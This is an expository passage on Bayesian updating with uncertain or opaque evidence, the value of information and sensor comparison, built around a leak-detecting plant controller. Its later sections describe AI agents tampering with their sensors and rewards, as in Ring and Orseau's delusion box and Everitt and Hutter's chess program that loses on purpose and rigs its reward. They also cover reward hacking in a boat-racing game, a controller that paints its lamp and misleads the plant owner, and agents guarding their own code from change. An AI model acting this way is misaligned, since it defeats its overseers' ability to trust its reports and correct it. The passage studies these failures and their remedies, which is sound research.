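More seriously, Salow showed that an agent could raise its confidence in almost anything it would like to believe by conditionalizing on opaque evidence. Suppose you would like to believe that you are popular, but you put the probability at only 1/3. As Gallow describes the method, you ask a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under one of three cups. If you are popular, the friend hides it under cup 2. If not, the friend tosses a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows you that either cup 1 or cup 3 is empty.

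Suppose the friend lifts cup 1, and your evidence is just "the ball is not under cup 1". Conditionalizing on this raises the probability that the ball is under cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. If the friend lifts cup 3 instead, the probability also rises to 1/2. You can therefore be sure in advance that you will become more confident of your popularity. If you repeat the procedure, your confidence rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

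The evidence here is opaque because "not under cup 1" can be true without you learning it. If the ball is under cup 2, your friend could show you either of the other cups. If you conditionalize on "my friend showed me that cup 1 was empty", your credence stays at 1/3, because your friend is as likely to lift cup 1 when you are popular as when you are not.

Salow's method wouldn't work on most people, because they would remember which cup the friend lifted. It would work on a controller that stores conclusions and discards their source. Suppose exactly one of three sections of pipe is leaking, and an inspector who knows which one always names a sound section other than section 2. A controller that records only that the named section is sound will raise its probability that section 2 is leaking, whichever section the inspector names.

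Salow concludes that externalism is false, but Gallow thinks it may be true and rejects conditionalization instead. If you know that your probability will soon be 1/2 whatever you see, you should make it 1/2 now. But then conditionalizing would raise it again, so a conditionalizer can never settle on a starting probability. Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection excludes such cases by requiring an agent's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Gallow's rule always satisfies this principle.

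A reply based on work by Adam Elga is that you should defer to your later self only after it has been told what its evidence is. With that information, its probability for cup 2 would go back to 1/3. Gallow answers that your later self does not need the information to judge its belief about cup 2. Conditionalization supports 1/2 whether the evidence is "not under cup 1" or "not under cup 3", so your later self will be certain that 1/2 is right.

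A bookmaker can exploit such an agent. Before the friend lifts a cup, the agent would sell for $20 a ticket that pays $60 if the ball is under cup 2. Afterwards, the agent would buy an identical ticket for $30. The agent loses $10 wherever the ball is.

Das (2022), in *Externalism and exploitability*, examines how far such Dutch Book arguments support conditionalization. The abstract of a talk on the same argument at the Jowett Society (2018) gives the main result. An updating plan is immune to these bets if and only if it is transparent and reflective. Roughly, an agent with a transparent plan is certain exactly what its evidence is, and an agent with a reflective plan can't arrange an inquiry that is guaranteed to raise its confidence in a claim. If externalism is true, conditionalization sometimes violates one or both conditions. (Das, in *Externalism and the Value of Information*, finds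 a similar tension between externalism and the principle that an agent should use free evidence.)

The cups example violates reflectiveness, while the clock with whole minutes violates only transparency. The clock's viewer does not expect to become more confident of any particular time. Yet after glimpsing the clock at 4:05, a conditionalizer would pay $20 for a ticket that pays $30 if the time is 4:04 or 4:06. The viewer has that evidence only when it is 4:05, so the ticket never pays. However, the bookmaker must know what the viewer's evidence is to choose which ticket to offer, and the viewer does not know this. Losing to someone better informed is a weaker sign of irrationality than losing in the cups example, where the bookmaker needs no such knowledge.

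### Does "I registered red" only move the problem inward?

Many of these difficulties disappear if the controller's evidence is "I registered red" and the controller can't be wrong about that. But an agent may also be wrong about its own experience. Schoenfield gives the example of a radio listener who doesn't notice the reporter's British accent, even though it is part of what they hear.

Borchert argues in *Reflection, Fallibilism, and Doublethink* that every theory on which a rational agent can be wrong about its evidence faces the same problem. He imagines three people, each about to look at a jelly bean that is either red or orange. Jim thinks experience gives him evidence about the bean itself, and that this evidence is occasionally false. Tim thinks his evidence is what he knows. Hashim thinks his evidence is only how the bean looks to him.

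Jim, Tim and Hashim each allow a 0.001 chance of being wrong about their evidence. Jim and Tim would each have become certain that the bean was red, but on reflection they stop at 0.999. Hashim only ever claimed to know how the bean looks, but he might misjudge that too, so he can't simply conditionalize on "it looks red". He has to consider the possibility that he judges it to look red when it really looks orange.

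Borchert suggests that people who accept such fallibility should adopt a kind of doublethink, granting that rational agents are sometimes wrong about their evidence but updating as if they themselves were not. This does little harm when the error rate is one in a thousand, but a controller that misreads its evidence one time in twenty would end up with a credence of 0.667 instead of 0.501.

Under Schoenfield's rule, an agent that learns P becomes certain that it learned P. The rule doesn't require it to learn that it learned this, so there is no endless series of further certainties. If its evidence is already "I registered red", it conditionalizes on "I learned that I registered red" and nothing further. It must still be certain of that proposition, which is what Hashim doubts.

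Gallow describes a way to do without that certainty. In the example, someone with shaky hands sits in a room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and the person tries to press the matching button but sometimes hits a neighboring one. Each button changes the person's beliefs, which appear on a display outside the room where the person can't see it. The question is what change each button should make.

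If pressing button 2 makes the agent certain that the screen showed 2, they will be certain of a falsehood whenever they press it by mistake. Pressing it could instead make them certain that they pressed button 2, which would always be true, but Gallow thinks their evidence does not justify that certainty. If the agent has an 80% chance of pressing the right button, then under Gallow's rule, pressing button 2 makes them 80% sure that the screen showed 2, 10% sure that it showed 1, and 10% sure that it showed 3, but only 66% sure that they pressed button 2. The agent has therefore updated their beliefs but is uncertain what they now believe.

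This also suggests that, for a machine, the regress stops at the registered reading, which can trigger the update directly, as a closed relay turns on a lamp. The controller doesn't first have to establish what it registered. Its designer needs to know how often each internal state occurs with and without a leak, but the controller needs no further sensor to check that state. Gallow has no advice for an agent that might end up with beliefs it had not planned to adopt on any reading, as a controller might if its memory fails.

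*Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) considers how to build a robot that learns from light sensors. The same electrical signal can come from a red cube in white light or a white cube in red light, so the signal alone doesn't determine the cube's colour. With a sensor model and Bayes' theorem, the robot can take into account what it has already learned, for example that the light is probably red. It would lose that information if it instead assigned each explanation a probability equal to how often that explanation usually accompanies the signal. If the sensor model is part of the robot's general beliefs, the robot can also revise the model as it learns.

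The robot now conditionalizes on the signal itself, which would seem to require beliefs about the electrical events in its circuits. But a robot that looks for mushrooms shouldn't have to understand electronics. Schwarz therefore adds propositions he calls imaginary to the robot's beliefs. They can be labels, such as A, B and C. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the corresponding label and conditionalizes on it. The label need not describe the signal, the robot's experience or anything in its surroundings.

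The controller could apply label A whenever it enters the internal state that registering red causes. It would then need to know only that A occurs in 86% of looks with a leak and 9.5% of looks without one, which again gives 0.501. Hashim's doubt does not arise, because there is no separate fact about how A looks for the controller to misjudge. The controller can still be wrong about the pipe. If a technician swaps two wires so that A follows a green lamp, the controller will be as certain of A as before but will draw the wrong conclusion about the pipe. The error is then in its sensor model, and it can find and correct that error by comparing its labels with what the repair crews find.

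## Deciding whether to act on, check or ignore a reading

Once a controller has a probability for a leak, it can shut down, carry on, or check further by looking at another lamp, sending somebody to inspect the pipe, or having the lamp tested. Each check takes time or other resources, so the controller has to estimate beforehand how much the information would improve its decision.

### What a reading is worth

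Without the lamp, the controller carries on, with an expected loss of 10. With the lamp, it shuts down on red. The lamp is red in 13.5% of readings and each shutdown loses 30, which contributes 4.05 to the expected loss. In another 1% of readings there is a leak but the lamp is green, which contributes 1. The expected loss with the lamp is therefore 5.05, so a reading is worth 4.95, and the controller should take one if doing so loses no more than that.

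This figure averages good and bad results. The lamp reveals a leak in 9% of looks, which saves 70, and gives a false alarm in 4.5%, which wastes 30.

Information has value only if some reading would change what the agent does. In the newer plant, where a leak has a prior probability of 0.01, the controller carries on whichever colour the lamp shows. The lamp therefore has no value there, even though a red light makes a leak about 15 times more probable.

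The same test applies to a second, independent lamp. If the first lamp shows red, the controller would shut down at a cost of 30. If the second lamp then shows green (probability 0.383), the probability of a leak drops to 0.174, and carrying on costs only 17.4 on average. The second reading is therefore worth 0.383 × 12.6, or about 4.83. If the first lamp shows green, the second reading is worth nothing, because even a red would leave the probability at 0.174, below the threshold of 0.3, and the controller would carry on either way. A controller that always read both lamps would gain an average of only 0.65 per look from the second. If reading the second lamp costs 1, the controller should read it only when the first shows red.

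An inspector who can see for certain whether the pipe is leaking is worth more. If p is the probability of a leak, an inspection is worth

70 × p when p is below 0.3, because it catches leaks that the controller would have left unattended

30 × (1 − p) when p is above 0.3, because it prevents needless shutdowns.

The value of an inspection peaks at 21, at the threshold, where the controller is least sure what to do. It is 10 after one red, but only about 0.8 after one green or two reds. If an inspection costs 5, the controller should order one when p is between about 0.07 and 0.83.

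Checking can also cost more in one state than in another. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that the agent can subtract these costs state by state before averaging. Suppose a leak does an extra 10 of damage while the inspector walks to the pipe. After one red, the expected cost of inspecting is 5 + 0.667 × 10 = 11.7, which is more than the inspection is worth, so the controller should shut down at once.

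### Trusting a lamp too much or too little

Now suppose the lamp is dead with probability d, and a dead lamp shows red half the time whatever the state of the pipe. The hit rate becomes 0.9 − 0.4d and the false-alarm rate 0.05 + 0.45d. A controller that shuts down on red has an expected cost of 5.05 + 14.95d:

| Probability that the lamp is dead | Leak, after red | Cost of acting on red | Cost of ignoring the lamp |
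|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 5.05 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.394 | 8.04 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.220 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |

At d = 0.2, a reading is still worth 1.96. Above about d = 0.33, a red lamp should no longer trigger a shutdown.

A controller that assumes every lamp is sound relies too much on a doubtful one. At d = 0.2 this does no harm, because shutting down is the right choice both at the probability it calculates, 0.667, and at the correct one, 0.394. At d = 0.5 it loses 12.5 on average, more than the 10 it would lose with no lamp. It still calculates an expected loss of 5.05, so it can't detect the problem from that calculation.

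An agent can also trust a sensor too little. A controller that wrongly thinks a working lamp is probably dead ignores it and loses 4.95 per look. It can't lose more than that, because ignoring a sensor leaves it no worse off than not having one, whereas the loss from trusting a sensor too much has no such limit.

Which colour is more dangerous to overtrust depends on the costs. If an unattended leak cost 1,000, a controller without a lamp would keep the plant shut, at a cost of 30. Trusting a lamp too much would then do harm when a green light led the controller to run the plant. With a lamp that is dead half the time, carrying on after every green and shutting down after every red would cost 39.5, more than keeping the plant shut.

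An agent that unknowingly misreads a good sensor is in the same position. Misreading a quarter of all looks has exactly the same effect as a lamp with d = 0.5. *The benefits of being misinformed* (Roel and Staab, 2021) proves a general version of this result for agents unaware of their own misreadings. For almost any prior, if an agent's plan depends on a signal, there is some degree of misreading at which the agent would do better to ignore the signal and always take the same action.

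### When to test or repair the lamp

A test that shows whether the lamp is dead lets the controller use a working lamp and ignore a dead one. At d = 0.2, this lowers the expected cost from 8.04 to 6.04, so a test before the look is worth 2. The test is worth most, about 3.3, at d = 0.33, where using the lamp and ignoring it have the same expected cost.

The test is more useful after the controller has seen the reading. If the lamp is red, the probability that it is dead rises from 0.2 to 0.48. If the test then finds it dead, the probability of a leak returns to 0.1 and the controller saves 20, so the test is now worth 0.48 × 20 = 9.6. After a green reading, the controller would carry on whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing for that decision. Inspecting the pipe after a red reading from this lamp would be worth 18.2, almost twice as much as the test, but the test result also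 helps with later readings.

Replacing the lamp with a working one saves 2.99 on the first look and some amount on later looks. The total is less than 2.99 times the number of looks, because the agent would eventually recognize a dead lamp from its showing red too often.

Checking only after reds works best for the current decision, but occasional checks after greens are still worthwhile because the controller can't estimate the hit rate without them.

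### Why free information does not hurt

In these examples, a controller with the right sensor model never had a reason to avoid a free reading. I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that an agent never lowers its expected utility by getting free information before it chooses, provided it conditionalizes on that information and then maximizes expected utility. Pettigrew traces the result to Janina Hosiasson in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved it, in the note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, published posthumously in 1990.

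The lamp shows how the proof works. Each entry below is the contribution of one colour to the expected cost of an act:

| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Shut down | 4.05 | 25.95 | 30.00 |
| Cheaper act for each colour | 4.05 | 1.00 | 5.05 |

A controller that doesn't look has to choose one row for both columns. A controller that looks can choose the cheaper entry in each column. It could still choose the same row twice, so it can't do worse on average. In symbols, with readings e, states s and acts a,

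Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(e and s) × U(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(e and s) × U(a, s).

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow, 2017) compares this to setting taxes. If each American state gets the tax regime that maximizes income there, total income is at least as high as under any single regime for the whole country.

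The gain is strictly positive if there is a nonzero chance of a reading that makes the agent's original choice no longer the best. The theorem concerns averages, so a particular reading can still mislead. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence for agents that use Jeffrey's rule, and *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to a variant of Pearl's virtual evidence.

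The proof assumes that looking uses no resources and does not affect the state or the outcomes. It also assumes that the agent is sure in advance that it will conditionalize and then choose the best act by its new probabilities. Finally, the possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, which means exactly one of them is true and the agent learns which.

### Comparing two sensors

Good's theorem compares having a sensor with not having one. A plant that can afford only one lamp must choose between two sensors, and which is better may depend on the stakes. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) shows when one is at least as good as the other whatever the stakes. It calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent using the first can match any expected losses it could achieve with the second.

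If an agent can imitate sensor B by randomly scrambling sensor A's readings, it knows that A is at least as informative as B without going through every decision problem. Statisticians call this scrambling garbling. A lamp that is dead with probability 0.2 is a garbled version of a sound lamp, since anyone could produce its readings by replacing a random fifth of the sound lamp's readings with coin tosses. It therefore can't be the better lamp, whatever the costs or priors.

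For problems with two states, such as leak and no leak, Blackwell proved the converse, that if A is more informative than B, some garbling of A reproduces B. Sherman and Stein extended this to more states for experiments with finitely many results, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed the limit on the number of results.

With two states, the comparison depends only on the rates of false alarms and misses. A rival lamp with a hit rate of 0.91 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 catches slightly more leaks than the original but is less informative. If the controller treated a random 15.8% of the original's green readings as red, it would match the rival's false-alarm rate and have a higher hit rate, 0.916.

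If a rival lamp has a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, neither lamp's readings can be used to reproduce the other's performance. At the usual costs the original is better, with an expected cost of 5.05 compared with the rival's 8.47. If an unattended leak cost 1,000, the rival would be better, at 9.37 compared with 14.05. Many pairs of sensors are like this, so a buyer often can't rank them without knowing the costs and the base rate.

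Blackwell also showed that the ranking still holds when sensors are combined. If sensor B is a garbling of sensor A, adding the same independent third sensor to both never reverses their order. Several independent readings of A are also at least as informative as the same number of readings of B. The controller can therefore replace a lamp with a more informative one without rechecking the others, as long as the lamps' errors are independent.

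### When a free look makes things worse

An agent that can't identify its own evidence may do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow's example is the unmarked clock, here with 60 positions. If the hand is at 53, the agent's evidence is only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. The agent can buy two bets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even.

Before a conditionalizer looks, each bet has a 50% chance of paying, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three positions the evidence leaves open are even, so the conditionalizer buys the bet on even. If the hand is at an even position, it buys the bet on odd. It loses 60 cents either way, and it can work this out before it looks. The possible pieces of evidence overlap, so they don't form a partition and Good's proof doesn't apply.

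One objection is that an agent can't act on probabilities if it doesn't know what they are. Ahmed and Salow reply with the ancient story of Chrysippus's dog, which smells no quarry on two of three paths and sets off down the third. The dog acts reasonably on its belief without knowing that it has one. Another objection is that a glance would make the middle position the most probable. If the true position got a probability of 0.8, looking would be profitable. But they show that looking is still a mistake at some price whenever each neighbouring position gets more than 0.25. To make such probabilities plausible, they imagine a viewer who has to guess the position, is right one time in three and is never off by more than one position.

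That viewer could make money. Suppose the true position is equally likely to be the guess or either of its neighbours, and the viewer conditionalizes on having made the guess. After a guess of 53, the position is even with probability 2/3, so the bet on even has an expected profit of about 7 cents. The three possible positions here centre on the guess, which the viewer knows, whereas in Ahmed and Salow's case they always centre on the true position, which the viewer can't identify. The counterexample therefore applies to agents that conditionalize on evidence they can't identify. Gallow explains that this practice also permits deliberate self-delusion. The counterexample doesn't apply to a machine that conditionalizes on its registered reading with a correct model of its errors.

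A partition is sufficient for Good's result but not necessary. Pettigrew describes weaker conditions from John Geanakoplos that are also sufficient: the evidence is always true, the agent also learns that it has this evidence, and any two pieces of possible evidence either exclude each other or one entails the other. Kevin Dorst and colleagues found a condition, Total Trust, that is both sufficient and necessary. It requires that, for any quantity, if the agent supposes that its later self will estimate the quantity at t or more, its present estimate on that supposition is also at least t. A controller fails this test if it knows that the lamp is dead half the time but also knows that it will forget this when it looks. After a red, its later self will put the probability of a leak at 0.667, but the controller's present probability of a leak, supposing its later self gives that estimate, is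 0.22.

Even an agent that fails the test should look before some decisions. In Pettigrew's 12-position version of the clock, looking helps with a bet on which half of the dial the hand is in, although it hurts with a bet on whether the hand's position is odd or even.

### Avoiding information to avoid risk

Good's theorem also assumes that an agent should maximize expected utility. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The economist Maurice Allais described this combination of preferences in 1953. Together they violate expected utility theory, but several rival theories allow them.

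One of them is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose the controller is cautious and squares these probabilities. Carrying on without a lamp is then worth

−100 + 0.9² × 100 = −19.

This controller shuts down once the probability of a leak exceeds about 0.16. Now offer it a free look at a lamp that is dead half the time, and suppose it knows this. After a red, the probability of a leak is 0.22, so it will shut down. After a green, it will carry on. Looking first therefore leads to an unattended leak in 3% of cases, a shutdown in 31.75% and no loss in the rest, which is worth

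−100 + 0.97² × 70 + 0.6525² × 30 = −21.4.

So the controller would accept some loss to avoid looking at the lamp. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would be indifferent, since it would ignore a lamp this unreliable. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that declining evidence can be rational in such cases, when the gains from good evidence do not offset the risk of misleading evidence. The lamp has a 24.75% chance of causing a needless shutdown and a 7% chance of revealing a leak.

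Critics reply that such an agent can be exploited, because anyone who controls the lamp could charge it for keeping the lamp covered. Ahmed and Salow list several answers: such people hardly exist, the agent could avoid them, and, according to some philosophers, rationality applies to an agent at each moment, so its choices over time need not fit together. Ahmed and Salow do not endorse these answers, but they point out that the value of free information is not a neutral argument against Buchak's theory, since anyone who accepts her attitude to risk has a reason to doubt that free information is always worth having.

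Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further and argue that, if this attitude to risk is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that similar exceptions arise when an agent uses a set of probabilities. The alarm that might be wired backwards was one example, under a worst-case rule. Pettigrew adds that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the state.

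Ahmed and Salow propose a replacement that neither of their counterexamples refutes. An agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, an engineer could wire the lamp to a relay that shuts the plant down on red, and the controller would get the full 4.95 without looking. A controller that looks for itself and misreads 5% of lamps gets only 3.46.

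An agent that can base its policy on the lamp can still choose to carry on whatever the lamp shows, or to shut down whatever it shows, so it loses no option and may gain better ones. With a half-dead lamp, the cautious controller would choose to carry on whatever the lamp showed and keep its −19. But it would need a way to commit to that policy, because once the lamp showed red it would prefer to shut down.

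### Can a wrong prior help?

Roel and Staab show that two errors can partly cancel. In their main example, a doctor sees a patient who may have an infection, and can treat at once, not treat, or order a test and then decide. The right choice is worth 5 if made at once and 4 after a test, because of the delay. The wrong choice is worth 0. The test is right 75% of the time, so testing is worth 3 on average (0.75 × 4), and it is the best option when the probability of infection is between 0.4 and 0.6.

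Suppose a laboratory technician records a fifth of the positive results as negative, and the doctor doesn't know. If the true probability of infection is 0.59, these errors reduce the value of testing to 2.73, below the 2.95 for immediate treatment. A doctor with the correct prior still orders the test, and does worse than one who wrongly puts the probability at 0.65 and treats the patient at once.

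Correcting one of an agent's errors can make it worse off if another error remains. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, but two doctors both have a prior of 0.59. The doctor who knows about the technician's errors treats at once, which is worth 2.5. The doctor who doesn't know about them orders the test, which is worth 2.8.

The reverse, compensating for a doctor's wrong prior by falsifying the test results, is harder. It can help only when, given the true probability, the doctor should take the same action whatever the test shows. Errors that affect positive and negative results equally never help.

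A wrong prior could also help the overtrusting controller. If it believed that leaks had a probability of 0.02, a red lamp would raise this only to 0.27, so it would carry on. With a lamp that was dead half the time, it would then lose 10 instead of 12.5. But a controller with the correct prior that knew about the fault would also lose only 10. Roel and Staab prove in general that an agent with both errors never does better than one that has the correct prior and allows for its misreadings. A designer would have to know about the fault to choose a prior that cancelled it, and could then put the fault in the sensor model instead.

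The wrong prior also affects every other decision. If somebody repairs the lamp, the controller will keep ignoring it and lose 4.95 per look. If the lamp is out of use and an inspection costs 5, the controller will value the inspection at 1.4 instead of 7, so it will decline it and lose 2 on average.

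## When the agent's own actions change what its sensors show

The controller can also alter the lamp. Repairing or replacing it makes the readings more informative, but a controller with a brush could paint it green. Painting it would be sensor tampering, which means changing the readings without changing the state in the way the readings suggest.

To allow for this, the sensor model needs a probability for each reading given both the state and the action. For a painted lamp,

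P(green | leak, painted) = P(green | no leak, painted) = 1.

Green now has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of a leak stays at 0.1 however often the controller checks. If the controller has no record of the paint, or its sensor model leaves out the effects of actions, it will apply the usual rates and wrongly lower the probability to 0.012.

Repairing the pipe also makes a green lamp more likely, but only by making a leak less likely. A crew that repairs four out of five leaks lowers the probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.02, and the probability of a red lamp from 0.135 to 0.067. Paint lowers the probability of a red lamp to zero but leaves the probability of a leak at 0.1.

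### Utility over readings and over outcomes

Whether the controller has a reason to paint the lamp depends on what its utility function ranks. Compare a controller that loses 100 whenever the lamp is red, and nothing otherwise, with the usual one, which loses only by leaks and shutdowns. Painting the lamp costs either of them 1. These are their expected losses, leaving out the crew's fee:

| | Loses 100 per red lamp | Loses by leaks and shutdowns |
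|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | 13.5 | 5.05 |
| Sends the repair crew | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Paints the lamp | 1 | 11 |

The first controller gains 12.5 by painting the lamp. It would prefer painting even to a free and perfect repair, because the lamp still shows red in 5% of looks when the pipe is sound. The second controller spends 1 on the paint and also loses the lamp's value of 4.95.

The first controller knows that a leak is as probable as before, but leaks don't enter its utility function. It may deceive the plant's owner if the owner also relies on the lamp. An owner who thinks there is an even chance that the lamp has been painted green should put the probability of a leak at 0.059 after seeing green. An owner who knows how much utility the controller loses when the lamp is red, and that it can paint the lamp, should leave the probability at 0.1.

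### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) imagines an agent that can repaint all of its sensors at once. Between the agent and the rest of the world, which the paper calls the inner environment, sits a device called the delusion box. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d for the box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

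o = d(oᵉ).

At first, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment. They don't know at the start that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that they have explored enough to think it probable. Four agents differ mainly in what gives them utility:

| Agent | Source of utility | Does it use the box? |
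|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to receive the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations directly |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

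The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists to use it. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ its average reward, between 0 and 1, if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than p, and not using it is worth less than p × r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values of p. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

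The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching its goal takes ten steps in the world but three with the box, a probability of 1/128 is enough. This agent is the most instructive for a designer. If an agent's program defines success by the sensor record, its utility function ranks sensor readings, even if the designer describes the goal as "keep the plant free of leaks".

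The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it wrote itself. The argument covers only a version that already knows the true environment, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They argue for all four results but don't fully prove them. The knowledge-seeking agent would make a poor plant controller. It would leave the lamp unpainted, but it has no reason to prevent a leak and might cause one in order to see what happens.

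Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. Once a reinforcement-learning agent controls its own reward, the main way it can still lose reward is through a change to its program. They argue that in a simple case, where the only alternative program always receives zero reward, this agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. By the same reasoning, a controller that gains from a painted lamp also gains from stopping anyone from scraping off the paint.

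### Utility over the states of a model

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should apply its utility function to its model of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, discuss his proposal and give a simple formal version. (Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal.) The agent works in three steps:

1. It learns from its past actions and readings how states of the environment change and how they produce readings.
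2. It applies a utility function u to the states in this model.
3. For each possible action a, it predicts which states will follow, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s), where B(s | a) is its probability for state s after action a.

Suppose the controller's model has four states, one for each combination of leak or no leak and painted or unpainted lamp. The controller assigns a loss of 100 to an unattended leak, whether or not the lamp is painted. Painting the lamp would leave the predicted probability of a leak at 0.1, so it would not reduce the expected loss.

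Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper if its utility depends only on the inner state, which is everything except the condition of its reward channel. It isn't enough for utility to depend on states of the world, because "the lamp is green" describes such a state just as "the pipe is sound" does. A model-based agent that assigned utility to green lamps would paint the lamp green, like any other agent that values readings.

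### Learning what to value from a signal the agent can alter

The designer of Hibbard's agent must write its utility function. This is easy for a controller with two losses, but it may be impossible for an agent that is supposed to make people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent learn its utility function from rewards, which brings back the danger that the agent will alter the rewards.

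In their model, a supervisor with the true utility function sees the state and issues a reward. The agent receives this reward after any tampering. It has two sets of beliefs. B predicts which state will follow an action and what reward r the agent will receive in that state. C is a prior over possible utility functions, which the agent updates by treating r as the utility of the state. The value of an action is

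V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s),

summed over states, rewards and utility functions. Without further restrictions, this agent tampers just as readily as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. It keeps only the utility functions that assign r to the state, so its expected utility there is always r.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to one that assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The program can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. A loss with a reward of 1 fits only the second function, so the program expects to become certain that losing is good, and values this plan at 1. It values the plan because the rigged evidence would make its goal easy to satisfy, not because it values the reward itself.

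Their remedy is to allow an action only if B and C predict the same rewards in every state that might follow:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r.

Here C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that assign r to s. In the losing position, C gives a reward of 1 a probability of only 1/3, while B gives it a probability of 1 once the program has fixed the sensor, so the rule forbids this plan. If an action passes the test, then

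Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = C(u),

summed over r. On average, the agent's beliefs about utility after the reward equal its beliefs beforehand, so it can't expect the evidence to move in a convenient direction. The value of the action reduces to Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s). Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position.

The same test would catch an error in a plant controller whose objective concerns only leaks. Suppose the controller uses one model to predict the lamp's color and another to interpret it, and the interpreting model doesn't account for paint. The controller predicts that a painted lamp will be green, and it will treat green as evidence that the pipe is sound. It therefore expects a loss of 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 if it paints the lamp, compared with 5.05 if it leaves the lamp unpainted. The test reveals the tampering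 because the predicting model gives green a probability of 1, while the interpreting model gives it only 0.865. A controller with a single consistent model couldn't make this mistake, because its expected posterior probability of a leak would always equal the probability its model predicts for a leak under that action.

Everitt and Hutter's theorem depends on several conditions:

- B and C agree in every state without tampering. The designer can try to ensure this by working out C from B in a few situations known to be clean.
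- At least one action passes the test.
- The agent acts once and receives one reward. They leave longer sequences for later work.
- Rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately alters them.
- The utility functions it considers don't favour tampering themselves. "Make the signal as high as possible" fits every reward the agent could receive, tampered or not, so rewards never count against it.

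Some tampering passes the test. A sensor stuck at 0 creates no mismatch in the neutral position, because both utility functions predict a reward of 0 there. Everitt and Hutter say that such a sensor would also pass in the losing position, but it would fail by their own definition, because C assigns zero probability to a reward of 0 there.

They also tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions. The ordinary agent always chose a state where a faulty sensor reported the maximum reward. For the restricted agent, two clean states were enough to recover C, and under most settings the test allowed only actions that didn't involve tampering.

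### Corrupted rewards and cross-checking

A sensor may also give false rewards in some places without any deliberate tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper also describes a real program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets for a high score, though it lost every race.

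In their formal model, the agent observes a corrupted version of the true reward, and the corruption can differ from state to state. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment. Their first theorem shows that if every pattern of rewards and corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

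The proof pairs each world with a second one in which every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The corruption also differs, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. Since the agent can't tell the two worlds apart, it behaves identically in them and misses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other. A controller has the same difficulty if its alarm is either 90% right or 90% wrong and it can't tell which.

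An agent can still do badly when it knows that few states have corrupted rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of problems in which, if at most two of ten doubtful states are corrupted, an agent that pursues the observed reward can lose 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1. An agent that pursues the true reward, and uses observed rewards only as evidence, can lose just as much. After exploring, it stays in the state whose observed reward it considers the best evidence of a high true reward. But its observations also fit a world in which that state is corrupted and nearly worthless, and the state with the lowest observed reward is the best one.

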